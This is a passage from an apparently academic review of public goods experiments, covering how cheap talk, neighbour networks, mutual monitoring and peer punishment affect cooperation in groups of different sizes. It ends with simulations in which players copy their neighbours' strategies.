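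Announcing numbers alone had no effect on average contributions. Bochet and Putterman reanalysed these games group by group and found that the announcements had made the groups differ more from one another. Some groups used them to agree on high contributions and did better than the best of the silent groups. In others, players announced high numbers but contributed little, and these groups did worse than the worst of the silent groups. The more players misrepresented their intentions in the early rounds, the less their group contributed later. So players did take the announcements seriously, but could use them to cheat as easily as to cooperate.

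### Why talk works

Talk might clear up misunderstandings about the game or make strangers feel like members of a group. It also lets people exchange promises and agree on a rule about what everyone ought to do. A five-minute conversation can do all of this at once, so experimenters have tried to allow one without the others.

Misunderstanding is the least promising of these explanations. Many players are confused about the linear game, and about a quarter of the game-related messages in the Brown chat rooms discussed the best strategy. A typical message pointed out that if everybody kept putting in $10, they would all earn $25. But a player who fully understood the game would also see that he would earn more by free riding, so better understanding could just as easily lower contributions.

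Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, tested several of the explanations with 216 people from small villages in northern Namibia. Some groups played a public goods game without talking. Others discussed a topic unrelated to the game before they knew there would be one. The rest learned the rules and then discussed what to do. Villagers who had discussed the unrelated topic contributed more than those who hadn't talked, and those who had discussed the game contributed the most.

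In two earlier studies, from 1977 and 1996, groups that talked about something unrelated cooperated no more than silent groups, but in a 2001 study unrelated computer messages increased cooperation. Hoenow and Pourviseh think the earlier designs may have had side effects, since participants already knew about the dilemma and had to avoid mentioning it. Their own design avoids this problem. Villagers in their study knew some of their group members and not others, and both kinds of talk worked mainly in groups whose members weren't already close. Friends and relatives seem to have less need to talk before they cooperate.

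Talking about the game improved the villagers' understanding of it, but this didn't explain their higher contributions. Talk also hardly changed what villagers expected others to contribute. If promises worked by reassuring listeners, those expectations should have risen. Hoenow and Pourviseh think people may instead feel bound by what they themselves have agreed to, which would raise contributions without raising expectations.

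Other evidence also favours commitments. David Sally's 1995 review of 37 studies, which Bochet and colleagues discuss, found that communication raised cooperation more when the experimenter suggested that participants could make promises. Most of the messages about the game in the Brown chat rooms were commitments to the common plan or remarks to keep up morale. Bochet and Putterman then added promises to the game with typed numbers. After the announcements, each player could send a ready-made statement promising a particular contribution, and the instructions described these promises as not binding. The promises raised contributions and earnings when players could also punish each other. Whether they helped without punishment is unclear, because Bochet and Putterman write in the abstract that they didn't and in the introduction that they did.

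Promises don't have to be mutual, however. Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009), in *Leading by Words*, tested messages that went only one way. 

One randomly chosen member of each group of four could write to the other three, who could not reply. The game was again linear, with m at 0.4 and 25 tokens a round. Contributions rose substantially and varied less between groups, and the typical group contributed everything. A single message before the first round raised contributions as much as a message before every round. Messages also raised contributions in a one-round version, where nobody could build a reputation. Three of the four players had promised nothing, so a clear proposal must be enough to persuade many people to contribute. This fits the idea of a shared rule better than that of an exchange of pledges, although the writer could still make a promise.

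These explanations lead to different expectations about large groups. If everyone has to speak, five minutes allows 75 seconds each in a group of four but only 3 seconds each in a group of a hundred. If one good proposal is enough, a hundred people can read it as quickly as four. If talk works by turning strangers into acquaintances, it could help most in large groups, where most people are strangers, but only if they get to talk to each other.

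### Talk in groups of different sizes

Feltovich and Grossman (2015), in *How does the effect of pre-play suggestions vary with group size?*, varied group size and communication in the same experiment, which few others have done. Groups of 2 to 15 people played a single round of a threshold public goods game structured as a stag hunt, in which taking part paid off if enough others did too. Each member picked a suggestion such as "Everyone should choose X", and the experimenters broadcast one of them at random. Suggestions raised cooperation and earnings, but this benefit fell sharply as groups got larger. It also fell in a follow-up where the whole group saw every suggestion. In an earlier version with groups of two to seven, *The effect of group size and cheap talk* (2013), the content of the messages mattered more than whether people could send them.

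Cheap talk should work well in a coordination game, because a player who believes that the others will follow a suggestion does best to follow it too. But, as with reciprocity, this belief is harder to hold when it depends on more people. A linear public goods game doesn't collapse when one person fails to contribute, but a player who is sure that the others will contribute can still gain by free riding.

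Groundnut farmers in Senegal gave nearly the opposite result. Aflagah, Bernard and Viceisza (2019), in *Cheap Talk and Coordination in the Lab and in the Field*, worked with 79 cooperatives whose members could sell their groundnuts together or separately. A cooperative gets a better price if it collects enough to reach a distant market or to bargain with local traders. A trader who comes to the farm pays less but pays at once. This is also a coordination game, and many cooperatives were stuck in the worse outcome, with members selling separately. In an earlier survey of 27 of them, only 11 had sold anything collectively in 2011, and in those only half the members had taken part. Nearly every farmer thought selling together would help, but 67 per cent expected other members to sell to the trader.

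After the harvest, Aflagah and colleagues asked every member how much he planned to sell through the cooperative. In a random subset of cooperatives, they revealed these plans at a public meeting just before the selling season. Members of those cooperatives sold more collectively, and the effect was stronger in larger cooperatives. The researchers found the same pattern in games they had run with some of the members six months earlier. They set the group size in those games themselves, which matters because large cooperatives may differ from small ones in many ways besides size. There is also weak evidence that the farmers with the smallest harvests earned more.

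Size weakened the effect of messages in one coordination game and strengthened it in the other. One likely reason is that the messages were about different things. A suggestion that everyone choose X shows what one person wants, whereas a list of planned sales shows how close the cooperative is to the quantity it needs, which a farmer in a large cooperative is unlikely to learn by talking to a few neighbours. The farmers also knew each other and would meet again, unlike people in a game with one round. Either difference could explain the results, and we can't tell from these studies which one does.

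In *Group Size, Communication, and Common-Value Public Goods*, Cox, de Geest and colleagues (2026) had 189 students play a linear public goods game in groups of 3, 7 and 21. In each round, the return m was either 1.2 or 0.04, with equal probability, and players didn't know which. Each player received a private signal, "High" or "Low", that was right 70 per cent of the time, and then chose whether to contribute all 25 tokens or none. In two-thirds of the sessions, players could send the group only the message "High" or "Low" before choosing.

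A player gains if the others believe that the return is high, so he has a reason to report "High" even when his signal was "Low". If the others follow the majority of messages, a lie helps him only when it changes the majority. In a larger group, a lie can fool more people but is less likely to change the majority. Cox and colleagues calculated that lying was worth 33 per cent of a player's endowment in groups of 3, 43 per cent in groups of 7 and 24 per cent in groups of 21. They expected the most lying in groups of 7, but players with a "Low" signal told the truth 79 per cent of the time in groups of 3 and 75 per cent of the time in groups of 7 and 21. Perhaps players thought about how many people they could persuade and not about how likely their message was to change the majority.

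Even so, the messages helped, especially in the larger groups. The table shows how often players contributed when their own signal was wrong, which is when information from others is most useful.

| Players | m was 1.2, own signal "Low": without messages (%) | With messages (%) | m was 0.04, own signal "High": without messages (%) | With messages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 51 | 73 | 51 |
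| 7 | 19 | 66 | 78 | 40 |
| 21 | 23 | 68 | 70 | 36 |

Messages made players more likely to contribute when contributing was worthwhile and less likely when it was wasteful. The messages made little difference when a player's own signal was right.

These messages served a different purpose from the conversations at Brown. With m at 1.2, a player gets back more than he puts in, so contributing is in his own interest and the only problem is that he can't be sure m is that high. If all the messages were honest, a player who counted at least three more "High" signals than "Low" ones, including his own, would expect a return above 1 and should contribute even if he cared only about money. When the return really is high, a margin of at least three occurs in 34 per cent of groups of 3 but in 93 per cent of groups of 21. Larger groups therefore gain more from talk because they have more information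 to pool. Nobody in this experiment could make a promise or propose a rule, so it provides little evidence on whether talk would persuade 21 people to give up money for each other.

None of these experiments let a group of more than 20 people talk freely before a public goods game, and Cox and colleagues leave free-form messages to future work. The closest case was accidental, as Isaac et al.'s students could talk to classmates between rounds. But the experimenters didn't control that talk, and the grade scale already makes it hard to compare group sizes, so this can't count as a test.

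### When people can talk only to their neighbours

If everyone in a large group could talk freely, there would soon be too many messages to read. In *Can we talk our way to efficiency?* (Mukherjee), people in groups of five each posted about two short messages in a minute. At that rate, a hundred people would post more than 200 messages a minute, or nearly four every second. Someone who saw only four neighbours' posts would have about nine to read a minute, whatever the size of the group.

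Mukherjee compared whole-group talk with talk among neighbours in a best-shot game, where the good needs only one contributor and a second contribution is wasted. His example is three farmers whose fields lie in a row. If the middle farmer pays to try out a new technique, both neighbours can learn by watching him. But he would rather watch them, and then both would have to pay, because they can't see each other's fields. In the experiment, investing cost 75 cents, and a player received 100 cents if he or any of his neighbours had invested. A player therefore earned more by investing if no neighbour did, and by not investing if one did.

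The 180 participants played in groups of five on one of three networks. The first was a line from A to E, and the second was a circle. The third, which Mukherjee calls asymmetric, was the line with an extra link between B and D, so players had one, two or three neighbours. In all three, two well-placed investors could serve everybody. After ten rounds without communication, groups played ten rounds with a minute to exchange free-text messages before each decision. In some groups everyone could read all the messages, while in others players could read only those of their neighbours. The table shows each group's earnings as a percentage of the most it could have earned.

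| Network | No talk | Talk among all five | Talk among neighbours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 61 | 77 | 84 |
| Asymmetric | 67 | 84 | 81 |
| Circle | 67 | 73 | 85 |

Talk among neighbours raised earnings in all three networks. Talk among all five players raised them in the line and the asymmetric network, but the gain in the circle was small enough to be chance. Everyone in a circle has two neighbours and the same reason to wait for somebody else to pay. In the circle, groups in which all five could talk sent more messages than groups limited to talk among neighbours, but more of their messages were off the subject and fewer proposed a plan. Mukherjee thinks that restricting talk to neighbours helped players concentrate on the people whose choices affected them. Only six groups played under each kind of talk on each network, so the ranking of the two kinds in any one network is uncertain.

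Who could talk to whom also affected who invested. In the silent asymmetric network, players with three neighbours earned $6.68 over ten rounds and players with one neighbour earned $2.93, because well-connected players could wait for others to invest. When all five players could talk, the gap shrank to $6.12 against $5.54. Players with one neighbour could now talk to each other and agree to take turns with the well-connected players. When only neighbours could talk, the well-connected players earned $6.56 and the others $4.25. Talk among neighbours made the group nearly as productive as talk in the whole group, but left the well-connected players with much of their advantage.

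These results should not be taken as evidence about the linear game. In a best-shot game, a player who says he will invest usually has good reason to keep his word, because his neighbours will then keep their money and he will get nothing if he backs out. Players broke 8 to 11 per cent of their commitments, but most of the time they only had to agree on whose turn it was to invest. In a linear game, everyone has to contribute every time, and each player would earn more by breaking his promise.

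### Free chat, single letters and clustered links

In *An Experimental Study on the Effects of Communication, Credibility, and Clustering*, Charness, Feri and colleagues placed people in networks of eight, linked each person to four others, and let linked players communicate for 90 seconds before each of 40 rounds. They then matched each player at random with one of the player's four neighbours to play a stag hunt with an added third option, C. A pair earns the most in total if both choose C, but a player who chooses C gets nothing if the other chooses anything else, and the safe option, A, always pays a player more than C does. Choosing C is therefore like cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. There is no shared pool, however, so the return to each player doesn't shrink as the network grows.

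Some players could write whatever they liked, some could send only the letter A, B or C, and some could send no messages. With free chat, players chose C 92.5 per cent of the time in one network and 99.1 per cent in the other. With single letters or no messages, they chose it less than 20 per cent of the time, and the difference between those two conditions was not significant. Players who sent the letter C then chose it only about a quarter of the time, while those who urged C in free chat chose it at least 90 per cent of the time.

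This matches the Brown results, where chat worked and typed numbers didn't, even though the games are different. Charness and colleagues explain it by assuming that people find it harder to go back on something they have written in their own words than on a letter they have clicked. Their chat logs show that players did more than make promises. In the first five rounds, 46 per cent of messages appealed to the benefit for everyone, while promises made up about 15 per cent of messages over the whole game. In the last 15 rounds, over 70 per cent of messages were small talk, and players still nearly always chose C. Once they had agreed on what to do, they apparently needed only to stay friendly.

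Single letters can work when keeping one's word pays. In the ordinary stag hunt, without option C, nearly 90 per cent of choices were the safe one when players couldn't communicate, but 75 per cent were the cooperative one when they could send letters. Letters also raised cooperation in the harder game when each player exchanged them with a single partner and then played with that partner. This is the closest these experiments come to comparing one conversation partner with four, and letters worked better with one. But the two versions also differ in who sends the letters. In a pair, they come from the person you are about to play with, while in the network only one of the four senders will be your partner, and that person has also been reading letters you can't see.

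The two networks had the same number of links, and any two players were at most two steps apart. They differed only in clustering. The clustered network can be drawn as a ring of eight, with each player linked to the nearest two people on each side. The unclustered network can be drawn as two rows of four, with each player linked to everyone in the other row and nobody in their own.

A proposal spreads faster in the unclustered network because fewer messages go to people who have already heard it. Suppose one player proposes C to his four neighbours, and each of them passes it on with a probability of one half. Three players haven't heard it yet. In the unclustered network, each of the three is linked to all four of those neighbours and has a 94 per cent chance of hearing it at the next step. In the clustered network, each is linked to only two of them and has a 75 per cent chance. As this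 reasoning predicts, more players in the unclustered networks had urged C by the end of the chat. Players there also earned slightly more, an average of 99 points a round against 94. The difference is statistically significant but small compared with the gap between free chat and single letters.

Earlier experiments without communication found the opposite, that more clustering led to better outcomes. Clustering may help people who can only watch and react to each other, because they keep meeting the same few players, but it may hinder people who can spread a proposal in words.

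None of these experiments varied the number of people each player could talk to in a linear public goods game. The closest is Mukherjee's circle, where players did better talking to two neighbours than to all four other members, but they were playing a best-shot game. The networks were also too small to show much about reach. Charness and colleagues' players were never more than two steps apart, and the two ends of the five-person line were four steps apart, with three people in between to relay a message. If each person in between passes a proposal on 90 per cent of the time, it crosses that line 73 per cent of the time, but it would reach someone 50 steps away, through 49 people, less than 1 per cent of the time. A link that skipped 40 of those people would raise the chance to 39 per cent.

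## Seeing and sanctioning a few neighbours

Neighbours who have agreed on a plan can still earn more by breaking it, but this is less attractive if someone can see what each player contributed and respond. Everyone can watch everyone else in a group of four, but in a group of a thousand each member can watch only a few others. Several experiments have tested how few are enough.

In most of these experiments, players could pay to fine each other, and in some they could also pay to reward each other. In the largest ones, players instead stopped helping a neighbour who had put little into the pool.

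### Two neighbours in a group of forty

Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016, *Think global, act local*) recruited 646 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and put them in 16 groups of 17 to 60 members, averaging 39. In every round, each player had 20 units and chose how many to pay into a pool, which the experimenters doubled and shared equally. In a group of 39, m was therefore about 0.05, and a player lost about 0.95 on each unit paid in.

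After each round of this game, every player played a prisoner's dilemma with each of two neighbours in a ring. A player could pay 6 units to give a neighbour 18, or do nothing, and could treat the two neighbours differently. If two neighbours helped each other, each gained 12 units. Players kept the same neighbours for 20 rounds, except that a software error reshuffled them once after the first round. When someone dropped out, the software made the players on either side neighbours. Players didn't know how many rounds there would be.

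In eight of the groups, players saw what each neighbour had just paid into the pool before they decided whether to help, while players in the other eight did not. Nobody saw the group average, although players could have worked it out by halving their share of the pool.

| | Neighbours' contributions visible | Neighbours' contributions hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in round 1 (out of 20) | 14.2 | 12.7 |
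| Average contribution over 20 rounds | 14.5 | 8.8 |
| Change per round | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Share of decisions to help a neighbour | 58% | 61% |

At these rates, contributions ended at about 14 units where neighbours could see them and about 5 where they couldn't. Some of the gap appeared in the first round, before anyone had withheld help, so players seem to have expected to be penalised for low contributions.

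Players helped about equally often whether contributions were visible or hidden, but when they could see contributions, they helped low contributors less. A neighbour who had paid less into the pool than the player received help 41 per cent of the time, while one who had paid at least as much received it 65 per cent of the time. The second figure is not statistically different from the 61 per cent in groups where contributions were hidden, so players were withholding help from low contributors and not giving extra help to high ones. They did this in the last ten rounds as well as the first ten, so they weren't just using early contributions to guess who would make a helpful partner.

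Withholding help from low contributors worked only when both neighbours did it. Low contributors raised their next contribution by an average of 1.4 units if both neighbours helped them, 1.5 if one withheld help, and 3.4 if both withheld it. Some rise is normal, since people who have just contributed unusually little tend to give more the next time. Where contributions were hidden, low contributors raised theirs by about 1.9 units whatever the neighbours did. Help also limited the drop among high contributors, who cut their next contribution by about 2.2 units if neither neighbour helped them but by only about half a unit if both did.

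The payoffs may partly explain why a single neighbour wasn't enough. Paying 20 units into the pool costs a member of a group of 39 about 19 units, and one neighbour's help is worth 18. A selfish player who could lose only one neighbour's help would therefore do slightly better by keeping the 20, but one who could lose both neighbours' help, worth 36, would do better by contributing. Players may also see one refusal as an ordinary selfish choice but two as disapproval of their own behaviour.

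### Why withheld help doesn't punish everyone

Responding to a free rider by paying less into the pool also hurts every other contributor, whereas withholding help reduces only the free rider's earnings, by 18 units. Withholding help is also easier to interpret, because a neighbour who sees that you paid 20 into the pool before refusing to help won't mistake you for a free rider.

A player who punishes a neighbour by withholding help saves 6 units at first but can expect to lose about 8.6 units of help in the next round. This is because players were about 48 percentage points more likely to help a neighbour who had helped them in the previous round, after controlling for the neighbour's contribution. The expected net loss of about 2.6 units leaves players some temptation to let others do the punishing.

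The ring also changes what a contribution is worth to the person who makes it. In the groups with visible contributions, each extra unit contributed to the pool was associated with a 1.9-point higher chance of help from each neighbour. That is worth 0.34 units per neighbour, or 0.68 for both. With the 0.05 from the pool, the contributor gets back about 0.73 of each unit. This figure is rough because it treats a correlation as an effect, but it allows a comparison with the experiment by van den Berg and colleagues, where contributions levelled off at about 63 per cent of the endowment when m was above 0.7. The players here gave 72 per cent.

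### One partner in a group of a thousand

Groups in the ring experiment varied in size, which allowed a first test of whether two neighbours are still enough in a larger group. Hauser and colleagues found no sign that final-round contributions were lower in larger groups where neighbours could see each other's contributions. But the test had only eight groups, and the margin of error was wide enough that a group of 60 could have contributed up to 6 units less than a group of 17.

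They therefore ran a ten-round version with 1,000 people. Each player had the same partner throughout and could pay 12 units to give the partner 36, so one partner could withhold as much as two neighbours together could in the ring. Half the players saw what their partner had paid into the pool. The other half saw the contribution of a stranger with whom they exchanged no help, so both halves had the same amount of information.

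Players who saw their partner's contribution gave 11.9 units on average, with no significant decline. Those who saw a stranger's gave 10.5, and their contributions fell by 0.14 units a round. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to 7 per cent of the endowment, compared with 29 per cent in the ring. One reason is that contributions fell by only about a unit over the ten rounds even among players who saw a stranger's, so there was little decline for partners to prevent.

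The thousand players were also never online together. Hauser and colleagues recruited them in fours and calculated the earnings from the pool after everyone had finished, so no one learned during the game whether others were contributing. The instructions made them a group of 1,000 by giving each player a return of about 0.002 per unit. The result is good evidence that partners can enforce contributions to a pool that returns almost nothing to them, but weaker evidence about how a thousand people behave when they can watch the total fall, as Pereda and colleagues' volunteers could.

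About 26 per cent of the 1,352 recruits didn't finish, because the game ended for all four players if one of them left. The dropout rate was similar in both halves, and contributions didn't predict who would leave.

How much players contribute seems to depend on whether they are seen by someone who can do something about it. In Hauser and colleagues' comparison, contributions fell when a player's partner couldn't see them, even though a stranger apparently still could. This counts against the researchers' suggestion that players cared less about their return from the pool than about being seen as cooperators.

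### When anyone can fine anyone

A more common design lets every player see what everyone else contributed and fine any of them. The Hangzhou experiment used it to compare groups of four with groups of forty. Players could spend one token to take three from another player. In the table, the first number in each cell comes from sessions that began with ten rounds without fines, and the second from sessions that began with ten rounds with fines.

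| Group | Contributions without fines (%) | Contributions with fines (%) | Tokens each player spent on fines | Low contributors fined at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 players, m = 0.4 | 27 / 44 | 62 / 63 | 10.6 / 6.1 | 61 / 67 |
| 40 players, m = 0.4 | 55 / 41 | 88 / 63 | 32.9 / 26.3 | 76 / 69 |
| 40 players, m = 0.04 | 15 / 9 | 32 / 27 | 8.5 / 9.7 | 35 / 48 |

Fines raised contributions in every kind of group. When m was the same, groups of forty did at least as well as groups of four but spent three or four times as many tokens on fines. When the multiplier was the same, fines brought groups of forty to only about half the level of groups of four, and by the last round of those sessions the effect of fines was barely detectable.

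The Hangzhou researchers blame a coordination problem. Suppose ten of the forty players contribute little and each of the other thirty spends one token to fine one of them. Each low contributor is then fined three times on average, just as in a group of four with one low contributor, but nobody can see whom the others are about to fine. If the thirty choose at random, about 41 per cent of the low contributors will be fined fewer than three times.

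Bad luck of this kind can't fully explain why so many low contributors escaped fines. In the groups of forty with m at 0.04, players together spent between 34 and 39 tokens a round on fines. If they had spread 34 tokens at random over the ten lowest contributors, each of the ten would have had about a 3 per cent chance of escaping, but more than half of the low contributors escaped. Players must have concentrated their fines on the same few people, imposed most of them in a few rounds, or fined others instead.

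In *Punishing free-riders*, Carpenter (2006) compared groups of 5 and 10 and found that the larger groups contributed no less than the smaller ones. A member of a larger group has to spread the money for fines over more people, but each free rider also has more people watching, and these effects roughly offset each other. However, the economist Marco Casari pointed out that in this design fines did more damage relative to their price in larger groups, which may have encouraged members of those groups to punish.

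In Carpenter's experiment, contributions were as high when each player watched both neighbours in a ring as when everyone watched everyone, but significantly lower when each player watched only one neighbour. In Hauser and colleagues' 1,000-person experiment, by contrast, one partner was enough to keep contributions steady. The researchers attribute such differences to lasting ties, because the earlier experiments reshuffled the groups every round to prevent reciprocity.

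### Who watches whom

Carpenter, Kariv and Schotter (2010), in *Network Architecture and Mutual Monitoring in Public Goods Experiments*, kept groups at four players and varied only the links between them. The 264 students, in New York and Berkeley, each had 25 tokens a round, with m at 0.4, and the software reshuffled the groups for each of 15 rounds. Everyone learned the group's total contribution, but players could see and fine only the people their links pointed to. A link could run one way, so a player might watch someone who couldn't watch them. Taking one token from a player cost half a token.

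The table lists all eight networks. Each player would earn 25 tokens if nobody contributed and 40 if everyone contributed everything.

| Network | One-way links | Contributions (%) | Players contributing nothing who were fined (%) | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Everyone is watched* | | | | |
| Everyone watches everyone | 12 | 56 | 48 | 31.6 |
| Ring, each watches both neighbours | 8 | 55 | 42 | 28.6 |
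| Star, centre and others watch each other | 6 | 51 | 47 | 30.7 |
| Ring, each watches the next player | 4 | 60 | 69 | 30.0 |
| *Someone is unwatched* | | | | |
| Three watch each other, fourth is isolated | 6 | 45 | 18 | 30.4 |
| Three in a one-way ring, fourth is isolated | 3 | 38 | 51 | 28.1 |
| One guard watches the other three | 3 | 33 | 37 | 28.3 |
| Line, each watches the next player | 3 | 25 | 25 | 27.6 |

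All four networks in which every player was watched by at least one other had higher contributions than the four in which at least one player was not. Once everyone was watched, extra links made little difference. Contributions in the ring, which has four one-way links, were as high as in the complete network, which has twelve. In general, players gave more when more people watched them, but the number of people they watched made no difference.

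Removing one link from the one-way ring turns it into the line, and contributions dropped from 60 to 25 per cent. The unwatched player at the head of the line gave only 20 per cent, which accounts for only part of the drop. The two players in the middle each watched one person and had one person watching them, like everybody in the ring, but they gave 27 per cent. They may have contributed less because they knew that one member of the group could free ride safely.

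Carpenter and colleagues think people fine more readily when the job is clearly theirs. In the one-way ring, each player has a single watcher, who can't leave the fining to somebody else and needn't fear being fined back by that player. In the complete network, three people watch each player and have to guess what the others will do, and the fines were smaller. But the smaller fines left the complete network with the highest earnings. Having to guess what other watchers will do is the same coordination problem seen in Hangzhou, though it did much less harm among four people than among forty.

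The evidence on any one network is limited. Only 16 people played in the complete network and 16 in the one-way ring, and several of the differences disappear after allowing for differences between individuals. The advantage of networks where everyone was watched is more robust, at about 5 tokens out of 25. In these networks, a chain of links also led from every player to every other, and the design can't separate the effect of this from the effect of being watched. A network of two separate pairs would have done so, because everyone would be watched but the pairs wouldn't be linked. Hauser and colleagues' 1,000 players were in effect 500 such pairs. Their contributions held steady where partners could see them, which suggests that having a watcher matters more than belonging to one connected network.

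Links can also affect contributions when they carry only information. *An experimental analysis of team production in networks* (Fatas, Meléndez-Jiménez and Solaz, 2010) compared a line, a circle, a star and a complete network in a linear game where players could see what their neighbours contributed but not sanction them. Contributions differed significantly between the networks, and the star was the most efficient of the three incomplete ones. Players behaved as conditional cooperators towards the people they could see.

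The two-way star also had the highest earnings of the incomplete networks in Carpenter and colleagues' experiment, although the two rings had higher contributions. When the links carry only information, the centre of a star is a natural example for the others to follow because they can all see that person. The arrangement depends on the centre behaving well. When there was one guard and nobody could watch them, contributions were 33 per cent.

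### When the neighbours gain nothing from the pool

People who can sanction their neighbours may not want to do so for the sake of the whole group. In *The role of peer reward and punishment for public goods problems*, Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu (2020) tested this with 584 Japanese students in groups of 4 or 16. In each of 15 rounds, players had 20 tokens that they could contribute to the pool, and then nine more that they could keep or spend on rewarding or fining others. Each token spent added three tokens to the other player's earnings or took three away.

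Players in groups of sixteen shared a pool with a multiplier of 1.6, so m was 0.1. In some groups, they could reward and fine all fifteen others, while in others they could do so only within a fixed local group of four. A token paid into the pool returned 0.4 tokens to the local four, so they lost as a group even though the sixteen gained. Further groups of sixteen had the same local restriction but a multiplier of 6.4, which raised m to 0.4 and the local four's return to 1.6 tokens. Ordinary groups of four served as a baseline.

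Contributions were lower, and fell over time, only in the groups where sanctions were local and contributing wasn't profitable for the local group of four. Contributions in the other three conditions were statistically indistinguishable. Players in groups of sixteen who could reward and fine anyone contributed as much as players in groups of four with the same multiplier, although m was a quarter as high. In the groups where contributions fell, players still exchanged rewards, which enriched the local four, but the rewards depended less on what people had paid into the pool.

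A local group of k people gains from its members' contributions only if k × m is above 1. With a fixed multiplier r, N must therefore be smaller than k × r, which becomes hard to meet as the whole group grows. With a local group of four and a multiplier of 1.6, the whole group can have at most six players. If people sanctioned only for the benefit of their local group, neighbours could almost never enforce contributions to a large pool.

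Hauser and colleagues' players did so anyway. In the ring, a player and two neighbours together got back about 0.15 of each unit that one of them contributed, and in the 1,000-person game the partners got back 0.004. Ozono and colleagues say the reason for the different results is difficult to identify because the experiments differed in many ways. One was online and the other in a laboratory, and they also differed in the form of the sanctions, the number of neighbours and what players learned about the pool.

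Two more differences may matter. In the ring, contributing everything cost about 19 units, and the two neighbours' help was worth 36. In Ozono and colleagues' local groups, contributing everything cost 18 tokens, and a player would receive 27 if all four spent their nine tokens evenly on each other. The penalty for being left out was therefore smaller, relative to the cost of contributing, than in the ring. The Japanese students also knew which round would be the last, and they rewarded each other less in it.

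Local ties may also compete with a global pool. *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* describes an online threshold game with 1,401 people, some of whom could cooperate locally as well as globally. The local option reduced global cooperation, and larger global incentives restored it. In the theoretical model of *Governing the Global Commons with Local Institutions* (Bodnar and Salathé, 2012), the spatial reach of sanctioning institutions strongly affects whether they can maintain a larger commons.

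So the ring results probably depend on neighbours being willing to make their local help conditional on contributions to the pool. Hauser and colleagues' players did this without being told to. Ozono and colleagues' players mostly didn't when it was against their local interest, even though each local group was small enough to agree on it.

### When punishment pays for itself

Fines can raise contributions and still lower a group's earnings. In Hangzhou, groups of four earned about as much over the ten rounds with fines as they did without them, and groups of forty with m at 0.04 earned less. Only the groups of forty with m at 0.4 earned much more, because each extra token in the pool produced 16 for the group.

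*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) examined when punishment improves welfare. The researchers varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size (2 to 20 players), the number of rounds (1 to 30), m (0.06 to 0.7), and whether players could chat. Most experiments change only one or two features and hold the rest fixed. They ran each setting with and without punishment, for a total of 360 conditions and 7,100 participants.

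Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 per cent of the endowment in the first wave of games and from 74 to 82 per cent in the second. To compare earnings across games, Alsobay and colleagues used a scale on which 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everybody contributes everything. Punishment lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63 in the first wave and from 0.72 to 0.68 in the second, though the second drop is only marginally significant. The effect varied widely across the 20 settings in the second wave, which they ran 8 to 12 times each. Punishment raised earnings from 0.63 to 0.81 in one setting and cut them from 0.72 to 0.40 in another.

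They then trained a statistical model on the first wave to predict how well groups would do with punishment in the second. It explained about half of the variation. Fifty-three academics and 500 members of the public made the same predictions. None of them beat the model, and the academics did no better than the public.

Chat was the most important feature in the model. When Alsobay and colleagues scrambled the data on which groups could chat, the model's error rose by 60 per cent. The next most important feature was whether the endowment started in the player's own account or in the pool, and scrambling it raised the error by 18 per cent. Punishment was more worthwhile when players could chat, and longer games increased its benefit only if they could. How much a fine cost the punisher and how much it took from the punished player hardly mattered.

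A likely reason is that a group that can talk can agree on what counts as contributing too little and who will impose the fines, while players in Hangzhou had to guess. But chat can also help players abandon the pool. In one game, 15 players used it to agree to spend all their coins every round on rewarding each other. They earned so much more than they would have by contributing everything to the pool that Alsobay and colleagues excluded the game as an outlier. Ozono and colleagues' local groups had reached a similar arrangement without talking.

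Alsobay and colleagues don't list group size among the features that are important or have a consistent effect, but size may still affect contributions. The model already included how much each kind of group earned without punishment, and it treated m as a separate feature, so it would have attributed much of any harm from size to those. Every player could also see and fine every other player, which is still manageable with 20 people. Alsobay and colleagues didn't test whether chat makes fines as worthwhile when players can reach only two neighbours, as would happen in a group of a thousand.

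## Copying others nearby and far away

Players can also copy the strategies of those they are linked to, which researchers have studied mostly by computer simulation. In most of these models, each player either always contributes or always free rides, but occasionally compares earnings with another player and may switch to that player's strategy. The simulated players don't reason about the game, make promises or punish anyone. In this literature, "communication" means seeing what another player did and earned, and then copying that player.

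Free riders always earn the most within a pool, so contributors are worth copying only if players belong to different pools. A contributor in a pool where others give a lot can then earn more than a free rider in a pool where others give little. The simulations therefore spread hundreds or thousands of players over a grid or a network, with a small pool around each player.

### Why contributors survive in clusters

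Martin Nowak and Robert May started this tradition in 1992. According to *Impact of interaction style and degree on the evolution of cooperation*, their players stood on a square grid, played a prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours, and copied whichever neighbour had earned the most. Cooperators survived by forming clusters, or patches of neighbouring cooperators, in which they mostly met each other. These clusters are different from the clustering of the network itself.

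Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, ran the same kind of simulation with pools of four and a multiplier of 3.4, so m was 0.85. Contributors always died out when players met at random but survived on a grid, though how many survived depended on the grid's shape.

| Neighbours per player | Clustering of the network | Share of contributors in the long run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 78 |
| 4 | 0 | 65 |
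| 6 | 0.40 | 65 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 28 |

Contributors did best where players had few neighbours, even though those networks had no clustering. Each pool had four members on every grid, so a player with eight neighbours played with three of them chosen at random each time. Hauert thinks this random sampling acts as noise, which helps free riders.

### Separating the people you play with from the people you copy

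On these grids, players copy the same neighbours they play with. In *Promote cooperation by localised small-world communication*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2008) separated the two groups to find out how contributions are affected by how many people a player can copy and how far away those people are.

Their players stand on a square grid, 51 by 51 in most runs, whose edges wrap around. Each player has a pool with the four nearest neighbours. Each contributor puts in 1 unit, the pool is multiplied by *r*, and the five members split it equally. A player's score is the payoff from that one pool. If *a* of the neighbours contribute, a contributor scores *r*(*a* + 1)/5 − 1, and a free rider with *b* contributing neighbours scores *rb*/5.

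Players can copy their four neighbours and also some others through extra links. Each player sends out q extra links, which work in both directions, so a player has 2q extra people to copy on average. The probability that a link goes to a particular player d steps away is proportional to d^(−λ). When λ is 0, distance doesn't matter. As λ rises, distant links become rarer. On a grid of 51 by 51, the formula gives roughly these lengths:

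| λ | Extra links that are two steps long (%) | Extra links longer than ten steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 92 |
| 2 | 16 | 38 |
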